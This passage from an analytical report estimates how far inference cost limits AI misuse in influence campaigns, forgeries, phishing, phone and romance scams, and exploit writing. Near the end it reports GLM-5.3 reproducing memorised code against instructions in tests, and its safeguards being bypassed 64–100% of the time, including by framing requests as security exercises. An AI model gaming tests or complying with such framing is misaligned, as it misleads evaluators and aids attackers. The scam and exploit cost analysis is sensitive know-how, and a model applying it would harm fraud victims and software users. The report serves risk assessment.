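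The disagreement is therefore about whether AI agents can build an audience and keep their accounts active with far less human work. Schroeder and colleagues describe plausible ways to do it, but they call the harms conditional and expect platforms to act if fake accounts begin to drive users away. The requests for login code show that operators are trying, but the known operations don't yet include a swarm with a large, genuine audience. An assessor should look for thousands of long-lived accounts run by very few staff, and for replies and followers that come from real people.

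Some operations don't have to compete for attention, however. A swarm that harasses a journalist has to reach only one person, who probably reads their own messages. Schroeder and colleagues also discuss the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It seems to be aimed at the programs that collect training data for language models. In both cases, more output can do more harm without a larger human audience, so each needs its own worksheet. The text is still easy to produce, and the limits are more likely to be the accounts or websites needed to publish it.

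### Applying the three tests

Ten times the inference budget would add very little to a covert campaign to change public opinion. The same accounts could post ten times as often, but mostly to the same followers, and the platform would have more activity to notice. The extra tokens would be useful mainly for conversations, if the operator could find people willing to talk.

A better model would help an influence operation somewhat more. In the Science study, ten times the training compute added about 1.6 points to the effect of a conversation. The larger gain would come from replacing the people who review posts and run accounts. If a new model could do that work reliably, the assessment should change, even if the model's arguments were no more persuasive.

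Free inference would make little difference to the operator of a botnet like the one Puri simulated, because the text already costs very little and free tokens would not bring them any more followers.

The bottleneck for this pathway is therefore delivery, which includes keeping accounts active and reaching people who will pay attention. The harm is still scale-limited, because it grows with the number of people the operation reaches. But the cost of running models doesn't determine that number, so a limit on bulk inference would do little to reduce it.

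### One well-timed forgery

Assessing a forged recording of a candidate, released two days before an election, requires a different formula. The attacker needs only one convincing clip, and making more could raise suspicion. Puri's voice-cloning simulation showed that hardware isn't much of an obstacle either.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has a 90% chance of making a convincing clip and a 5% chance that it spreads widely before anyone can refute it. If it spreads, the candidate loses 20,000 votes. The expected harm is 900 votes. A perfect voice model would raise that only to 1,000, while doubling the chance that the clip spreads would raise it to 1,800.

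The average is also misleading here, because the forgery achieves nothing in more than 95% of cases but could decide a close election in the rest. Gaining 20,000 votes through conversations would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million at Chen and colleagues' prices, and Prolific doesn't have enough American users to supply that many votes. Persuasion fades over ten months, but that doesn't help the target, because the forgery only has to work for two days.

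Delivery is still the bottleneck for the recording, but the attacker needs one trusted account or news outlet rather than thousands of fake accounts. A cap on tokens would not affect this attack, but a fast, credible denial might, and so might editors who check a recording before broadcasting it.

Some forgeries can do harm by reaching just one person. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's February report also forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics. Writing and sending one letter to one dissident takes almost no effort, so neither inference nor delivery limits the harm much. The main obstacle is getting the recipient to believe the letter.

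## Judging fraud campaigns

A fraudster often has to hold a separate conversation with each victim, which uses far more tokens than posting propaganda. If the cost of running models limits any everyday misuse, fraud is a likely example.

Most frauds involve finding targets, making first contact, keeping up a conversation and collecting the money. AI has made the first three much cheaper. It has helped less with collecting the money, which requires a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that the victim will pay into and the criminal can empty.

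Different frauds require different kinds of effort. A phishing email, which tries to get the reader to click a link and give something away, involves almost no conversation. A scam phone call lasts a few minutes, and a romance or investment scam can go on for months. A criminal who impersonates a company's finance director may need to fool just one employee one time.

### Why scammers wrote such crude emails

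People were joking about emails that offered a share of a Nigerian fortune long before language models could write them. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why the senders didn't name a less suspicious country. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

Herley argues that sending the first email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up somebody's time. Most people who reply to a believable email will become suspicious before they pay. Herley calls them false positives, because the scammer spends effort on them and gets nothing. A ridiculous story puts these people off at the start, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

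It is profitable to pursue everyone who replies only if:

share of repliers who will pay > C ÷ (G + C)

When 1% of the people who reply will pay, a fraud campaign makes a profit only if the net gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of corresponding with one person.

Suppose each victim loses $2,000 (an invented figure) and the scammer can send either a crude email or a plausible one to the same list of addresses.

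| | Crude email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Victims | 30 | 100 |
| Takings | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 in labour | $40,000 | –$200,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 20 cents in inference | $59,800 | $196,000 |

When people do the writing, the scammer breaks even if 1% of repliers pay. The crude email is profitable because 3% of its repliers pay, but the plausible one loses money because only 0.5% do. When a model does the writing, the break-even share falls to 0.01%, and the plausible email becomes a much better choice than the crude one. Another 70 people lose money, even though the scammer sends no more emails. Cheap inference can therefore increase the number of people worth pursuing as well as the number of messages.

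Herley said little about scams where corresponding with victims is free, noting only that an attacker with near-zero costs, such as a spammer, has no reason to limit the number of targets. A model that can handle the correspondence brings the costs of other scams closer to zero.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data showing which emails succeed. Crude emails might come from inexperienced scammers who can't afford anything better. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the emails, but there is now more direct evidence that labour costs affect whom scammers pursue.

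*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which build a victim's trust over weeks and then push a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors who had worked in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. One described having to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations so the team could decide whether to continue. The operations dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. They would have less reason to drop them if conversation cost almost nothing.

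### Phishing emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing. For two of the four groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email based on it. In one of those two groups, a person could then correct the result.

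| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the three higher figures could easily differ by 20 points in reality. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students from any discipline. The AI matched one good email, which is less impressive than matching an expert who researches each target. (*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, from February 2026, reports the same 101 participants and shouldn't count as a replication.)

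The savings were large, however. Researching a target and writing an email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the AI did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136, so an automated email brings in about $1.72 on average. Even if inference became ten times as expensive, most of the profit would remain. If only 0.6% of clicks lead to a payment, the average falls to 44 cents, and the same price rise would take nearly all of the profit.

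The result therefore depends heavily on what happens after the click, which the experiment didn't measure. The 2.35% figure comes from legitimate online marketing, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger test that included 7,741 staff at a German university. The system ran open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on one graphics card. It wrote a personalised email in about 45 seconds for less than three cents, including the web searches.

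Of the 3,310 people assigned a personalised AI email, 330 (10.0%) clicked. About 4% of those assigned a generic email clicked, whether a person or a model wrote it. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but most people in the generic groups had no public information online, so they may have differed from the personalised group in other ways. Among staff with such information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the generic human one, with roughly 300 people per generic email. On this fairer comparison, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2.

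A human researcher did better than the models. With five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write, the researcher got 24 of 99 people to click. But each click took 29 minutes of work, which would cost $2.64 at the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used. Each click on an AI email cost about 30 cents. A fraudster who wants thousands of clicks would choose the small models, but an intruder who needs one particular employee to click has good reason to write the email personally or pay for a better model.

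The university had warned its staff that phishing tests were coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. It also let the emails through its spam filter, though this may have mattered little, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The people with the most information online clicked least, at about 6%, compared with 12% to 13% for everyone else with a public profile. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that made an email feel personal. Putting more tokens into research may therefore help a phisher very little unless the model also gets better at using what it finds.

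Fraud against older people is a common concern. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers. That is close to the rate among the German staff, but the studies differ too much for a proper comparison.

### Phone calls

Phone scams used to need one caller for each victim. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) replaced the caller with GPT-4 Turbo and commercial services for transcription, speech and telephony. Each of the 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and received three calls, one of which was an attempt to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number.

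The system got the information from 52% of participants, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each call cost roughly 40 to 60 cents, and each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16 once failed calls were included. The secrets were fictional, and people protecting their own information would presumably be more careful.

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an agent could carry out the steps of a scam while talking. The researchers played gullible victims who handed over their details, so the experiment didn't test persuasion. The agents succeeded in 36% of runs. In the hardest scam, an agent had to log in to a real bank account, ask the victim for a security code and transfer money. The scam took 26 actions and about three minutes, and worked in one run out of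 five.

A successful bank transfer cost $2.51, mainly because the agent read so much web-page code. That figure excludes failed runs, and if each of those cost as much as the successful one, the cost per success was about $12.55. Even $2.51 was about nine times the cost of three minutes of work at the Russian wage. In 2024, the price of inference was therefore a reason for a gang with low-paid callers not to automate this scam. If the $2.51 cost fell fivefold each year, it would be about 10 cents by late 2026, less than half the cost of the caller's time.

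These agents used ready-made voices. A scammer who impersonates someone's daughter also needs a recording of her, but less than 30 seconds may be enough, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). Finding out who she is and whom to call may be harder.

### Romance and investment scams

Gressel and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that inference costs limit some misuse. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, mostly by following scripts, which looks like ideal work for a language model. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to translate, improve their wording and draft replies. But they still copied and pasted the text by hand, and none reported an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers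 cost less than the models.

A rough calculation makes this believable. Suppose a model sends a target 50 messages a day, and for each one reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation and writes 40 tokens. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, a week of messages costs $2.24, so replacing a worker who handles 30 such conversations would cost about $67 a week. A year earlier, when the price was five times as high, it would have cost about $336. The compounds don't pay trafficked workers a normal wage, but they do have to house, feed and guard them.

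That barrier depends on forced labour and on prices that have been falling. At the December 2024 price of the small model Phi 4, the same 30 conversations would cost about $4 a week. Phi 4 may not be convincing enough, but an operation with a sufficiently convincing small model would save money compared with almost any workforce. It would also have fewer people in one building, making it less exposed to police raids.

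Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people did so for the AI and four for the human.

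Participants also trusted the AI more, and most of them sent it far more messages. But the human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not experienced scammers whose captors punish them for missing quotas. The humans also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, so the apps may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing savings.

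Filters did little to catch romance-baiting scams, because the conversation is just friendly until somebody mentions money. The researchers ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. One, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 2% of them, compared with 98% of conversations from a tax scam, and the researchers judged the romance-baiting flags to be false alarms.

The insiders agreed that senior specialists take over to get the money. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. If the earlier conversations cost less, more targets would reach the specialists, who would have to work faster, grow in number, or choose their targets more carefully.

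### What the loss figures show

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of all losses in the report. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of this came from investment scams, which cost victims $8.6 billion with and without AI.

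The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. They include a complaint only if it mentions AI, and someone who has exchanged messages with a stranger for two months usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the stranger's messages. If the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied are typical, AI played some part in far more than the 7% of investment-scam losses that come from complaints mentioning AI.

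However, the figures don't measure how much AI added to the losses. A worker who used ChatGPT to improve a message might have taken the same money with a clumsier one. The compounds were large and profitable before they adopted language models. The $893 million figure could understate AI's uplift because most AI use goes unreported, or overstate it because victims would have lost some of the money anyway.

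Industry statistics are even weaker. Czybik and colleagues cite a claim by Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, that targeted phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. The claim is a good reason to investigate targeted phishing, but an assessor shouldn't put the 66% figure in a worksheet without seeing how the company obtained it. The $136 payment in Heiding and colleagues' calculation is also an industry estimate.

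### One fake video call

In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* lists two earlier cases in which criminals imitated an executive's voice. A British energy company lost $243,000 in 2019, and a bank customer's account lost $35 million through 17 transfers in 2020.

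The volume formula doesn't fit the Hong Kong fraud, which took $25 million and needed only one convincing call. Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool, at an income of $1.72 per email, would have to send about 14.5 million emails to bring in that much. Even if the criminals had spent $10,000 on computing, that would have been 0.04% of what they took, so a higher token price or a usage cap probably wouldn't have stopped them.

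A better model helps criminals impersonate an executive on a call until the fake is good enough to fool an employee, but further improvements help much less. The criminals also have to know who can approve a large payment, whom that person trusts and what kind of request would seem normal. They need recordings of the right executives and an account that can receive millions without alarming a bank. Collections of famous cases leave out attempts that failed at one of these steps, so they can't show how often this kind of fraud works.

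Criminals also impersonated executives before deepfakes existed. In business email compromise, a criminal uses email to pose as a manager or supplier and redirect a payment. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that this fraud cost victims $3 billion in 2025, by the FBI's count. Outside investment scams, the FBI linked only about $261 million of losses to AI. Even if all of that had come from business email compromise, it would be less than 9% of the $3 billion. Some AI use will have gone unnoticed, but this kind of fraud clearly doesn't require a deepfake.

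### What still limits fraud

The table applies the three tests from the worksheet. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Fraud | Ten times the inference | A better model | Free inference | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | More emails, if filters and sending domains allow | More clicks per email | Saves a few cents per email | Turning clicks into money |
| Phone scams | More calls at once | Fewer failed calls | Makes cheap callers easier to replace | Getting money out of the account |
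| Romance and investment scams | More targets, including doubtful ones | Might eventually handle the final stage | Removes the main reason to keep human writers | Labour for now, then specialists and laundering |
| Executive impersonation | Almost no change | Large gain until the fake is convincing | Almost no change | Inside knowledge and payment approval |

Romance scams are the closest of the four to being limited by inference, but even they would soon hit another limit. Herley pointed out that criminals can steal passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts. Suppose the gang in the invented example has mule accounts that can take 40 payments before banks freeze them. The plausible email then produces 40 victims instead of 100, only ten more than the crude one, and cheaper tokens would not raise the total above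 40.

Cryptocurrency weakens this limit, because no bank handles the money between victim and criminal once the coins have moved. ASIS International reports that 72% of investment frauds involved cryptocurrency, with losses of $7.2 billion. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years, so the largest syndicates seem to launder money effectively. The need for mule accounts is more likely to limit smaller gangs and frauds that rely on bank transfers.

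A company can also make the quality of the fake matter less. If a second employee has to confirm every large payment by calling a number already on file, the criminal has to fool that employee too, or intercept the call. Delaying payments to new accounts gives the victim time to have doubts.

Stolen data can help a fraudster more than a cheaper model can, because it shows whom to contact. People who have lost money to one scam are promising targets for a second scammer who offers to recover it. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, or about $133,000 per complaint. If one in ten people on a list of past victims would pay, a scammer could profit from talking to all of them even if each conversation cost $20.

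Cheap AI conversation weakens one defence that Herley proposed, which is to have people waste scammers' time by pretending to be interested. In the invented example, a thousand fake victims would cost the scammer $20,000 in labour if people handled the conversations, but only $200 in inference if a model did. The fake victims would do more damage if they reached the human specialists.

Investigators can warn real victims no matter who wrote the messages. Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has looked for people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and told them they are being scammed. HSToday reports that the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 per person.

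## Judging exploit writing and cyberattacks

People often use a computer break-in as the example of a harm that needs only a few good answers. Seger and colleagues used this example in 2023, but had no real case to cite. Models can now write serious exploits, and several organisations have measured the resources this takes. Their results only partly support the common view. A single exploit can be enough for an attack, but producing it usually takes millions of tokens and many failed attempts.

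The cost also depends on which step of the attack the model performs. An attacker first needs a flaw, either one that nobody else knows about (a zero-day) or one that the software's makers have fixed but some users haven't installed the fix for (an N-day). The attacker then needs an exploit for that flaw. After getting into one computer, they usually have to move through the rest of the network to reach anything valuable.

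### Finding an unknown flaw

Models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for flaws. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. The model found the first vulnerability in twenty minutes, and while people were confirming and reporting it, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

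The researchers then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. They spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do. Ben Asher and colleagues estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

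They thought this gave defenders the advantage, since a defender only has to find and fix a flaw. They also doubted the advantage would last, and they were right. A month later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

How hard it is to exploit a flaw also depends on the target. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* reports a test by the security researcher Sean Heelan on QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan gave GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 a previously unknown flaw and a series of scenarios with different protections. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all of them and Opus 4.5 in all but two, and together they produced more than 40 exploits. The newer Opus 4.6 mostly failed against Firefox.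 An assessor therefore shouldn't apply a success rate from one program to another.

### Turning a published fix into an exploit

Instead of searching for an unknown flaw, an attacker can study a security fix to see what was wrong. The resulting exploit works on anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Turning a fix into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

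Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models could turn software fixes into exploits, with the safeguards on its public models switched off. The researchers used fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models tried three times to exploit each flaw.

| | Firefox | Windows |
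|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits from Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits from the next-best model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of these. Microsoft bases such ratings on what human researchers can do, so an assessor who relies on them may underestimate the risk.

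Neither set of exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine. The Windows exploits give an attacker full control of a machine, but only if the attacker already has an ordinary user account on it. Xiao and colleagues also point out that attackers in a real campaign have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The study also shows that a "single query" can involve far more than one question and one answer. Each Firefox attempt could use up to 3 million tokens to trigger the flaw and another 3 million to exploit it. If every attempt on all 18 fixes had reached the limit at both stages, the total would have been 324 million tokens, or about 40 million for each working exploit.

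In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report a more complete attack with a model that anyone can download. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026. For each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. Each success took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000.

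That price leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. Divided among six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. An attacker would need some of this preparation, but probably less, because they wouldn't have to run a careful experiment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next attack of this kind may be more expensive.

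Exploits seem to have improved faster than their prices have fallen. The two crude Firefox exploits in Ben Asher's study cost about $2,000 each in the spring. By June, about $2,000 bought full control of a Windows machine from an ordinary account, and by October about $1,000 bought a working attack on the whole of Firefox. These tasks are too different to give a yearly rate, but about $2,000 could buy a far more useful exploit in October than in March.

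### Moving through a network

AISI has also tested what happens after an attacker gets in. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. One consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a particular flaw in a program. The 18 easiest are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the 8 hardest require more than ten years of security experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

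The other test is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network mentioned earlier. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI plotted the number of steps completed against tokens used, usually averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Narrow tasks | Simulated network attack | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
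|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Among the best of February 2026 | Further than Opus 4.5 | about $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | Similar to DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to GLM-5.2 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.5 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about $1.19 |

On the narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, though these were probably the easier tasks. On the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model even when it came out. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

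GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or has trouble keeping a long plan going. The difference matters to an assessor because a human operator who couldn't do the technical work might still be able to help with a long plan.

Newer models go further. McFadyen and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview has completed the whole attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, although the attacks weren't identical.

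AISI's network had no active defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. A company with a good security team would be a harder target. But AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### How far open models are behind

AISI concludes that the best open models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks and the higher one from the network attack, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

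Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. According to AsiaOne, the US assessment of GLM-5.3 found a lag of around four months. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, The Decoder reports.

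For writing exploits, the lag may already be at the short end of that range. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about five months earlier. The developer who writes jyn.dev notes that Anthropic has a financial motive to discourage the use of open models, but believes its warning in this case.

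An assessor might assume a lag of about four or five months if the pathway needs only an exploit, and seven months or more if a model has to carry out a long intrusion alone. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

Models that do gain this ability come with few safeguards. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Irregular recorded no refusals. Ament and colleagues told the model that the work was a security exercise, and neither the model nor any of the companies hosting it objected.

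### Comparing an attack with a botnet

A network attack appears to use far more inference than an influence campaign. The Brexit-sized botnet's posts totaled at most 10 million tokens, so a 100-million-token attack run uses at least ten times as many.

But AISI's total includes everything the model read, while the botnet's total covers only what it wrote. Adding 150 tokens of instructions per post raises the botnet's total to between 10 million and 25 million tokens, so the attack run is 4 to 10 times as large.

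Even this comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of the tokens in the attack run were probably text the model was rereading. An Opus run cost $85 per 100 million tokens, an average of 85 cents per million. That is less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's input price, although Opus isn't a cheap model, probably because providers give agents a discount for rereading text. Opus can't have written very much, since $85 would pay for only 8.5 million tokens of writing at Kimi's output price, even if all the reading were free.

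Comparing costs is fairer. One attack run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 or $85 with Opus, while the botnet's posts would cost $40 to $130 with Kimi, so by this measure an attack run and the botnet use similar amounts of inference. An exploit uses much more. It costs $1,000, roughly 8 to 25 times as much as the botnet's posts.

In these figures, the exploit needs more inference than the propaganda botnet, which reverses the usual assumption that propaganda needs a lot and hacking very little. The imagined intruder who wants only five good answers is a poor guide to attacks on well-defended software. A monthly limit of $200 of inference per customer would not stop the botnet but could interrupt work on the exploit. However, an attacker could get around the limit by opening several accounts or running an open model, and the limit would also stop people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

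### Why a budget can replace skill

Attackers can spend money on repeated attempts to find an exploit because a machine can check each attempt cheaply. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude worked best when it had a tool to check its work, because it could keep revising until it succeeded. If the check is reliable and each attempt has some chance of success, the attacker's overall chance rises with the number of attempts, as the repeated-attempts formula shows, and the attacker doesn't have to understand the answer.

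Lyptus Research found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens let it handle cyber tasks more than three times as long. It could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens, and about 10.5 hours with 10 million.

A more capable model needs fewer attempts. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview triggered seven of them in all 50, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. An attacker using Mythos Preview could often succeed on the first try, but with an older model might have to pay for many attempts or might never succeed.

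A single answer can take a lot of inference, as the attack on HAWK shows. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that was designed to be secure even against quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. According to The Hacker News (2026), the work used multiple agents and cost about $100,000. A person who wasn't a specialist in that kind of cryptography gave occasional advice on managing the project.

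Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the work needed to break a key. Halving the number of bits from 100 to 50, for example, would divide the work by about a million billion. The two larger versions of HAWK would still be impractical to break with half as many bits.

In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) is impressed by the result but doesn't treat it as an emergency. He notes that nobody had deployed HAWK, and that the attack ran in a few hours only against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. Green is more concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, since it extended tools that specialists already knew. Other systems may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had time to look for.

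Here the cost of inference does hold attackers back. Few criminals would spend $100,000 to look for a weakness that might not exist, although a government could afford to today. If the cost fell fivefold each year, the same search would cost $20,000 after one year and $4,000 after two.

A large budget isn't always enough. Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3 and failed. Their result suggests that the model's ability, rather than the price of tokens, limited attacks on Chrome in October, though they caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

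Checks can also go wrong. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers without showing the skill the test was supposed to measure. Xiao and colleagues used a second model to look for cheating in the Windows test. An attacker would worry less about cheating itself, but could still waste money on an exploit that works only in the test environment.

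Testing whether a step works is much riskier inside a victim's network than on the attacker's own computer, where a failed exploit wastes only a few tokens. In a live network, a failure can alert the victim and end the attack, a risk that AISI's simulation leaves out. A larger token budget can therefore make up for a lack of skill more easily in writing an exploit than in using one, and careful human intruders may keep an advantage over AI for longer in using exploits.

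### Using one exploit on many targets

An attacker pays for an exploit once and can then use it on everyone who has the same flaw. If a $1,000 exploit reaches 10,000 people, it costs ten cents per person. Moving through a network is different because every network has its own layout, so each new target needs another run. An assessor can separate the two:

total cost = cost of the exploit + number of targets × (delivery + inference per target)

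Suppose an attacker buys an exploit for $1,000 and uses it to try to break into 200 companies, spending $46 on inference for each attempt. If delivery is free, the inference costs $9,200 and the whole campaign costs $10,200. If 5% of the attempts succeed and each success brings in $50,000 (both numbers are invented), the attacker takes in $500,000 from ten companies.

If inference were free, the attacker's profit would rise by about 2%. If it cost ten times as much, the bill would be $102,000 and the attack would still be very profitable. A model that succeeded 20% of the time would raise revenue to $2 million. So the success rate affects profit much more than the token price does.

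With ten times the inference budget, the attacker could try 2,000 companies and might do ten times as much harm, but only if 2,000 companies still have the flaw and the attacker can reach them before they install the fix. An attack like this begins as a single-query harm, because it can't start without the exploit, and then becomes scale-limited. The worksheet needs both formulas, with the cost of the exploit entered once rather than once per target.

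The same exploit also loses its value over time. Firefox now ships updates every week, so someone who wanted a working exploit for every new version might have to pay $1,000 a week, or $52,000 a year. Using an exploit widely makes it lose value faster, because each use gives defenders another chance to notice it. An intruder with one valuable target therefore has a reason to save the exploit for it.

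### What attackers have done so far

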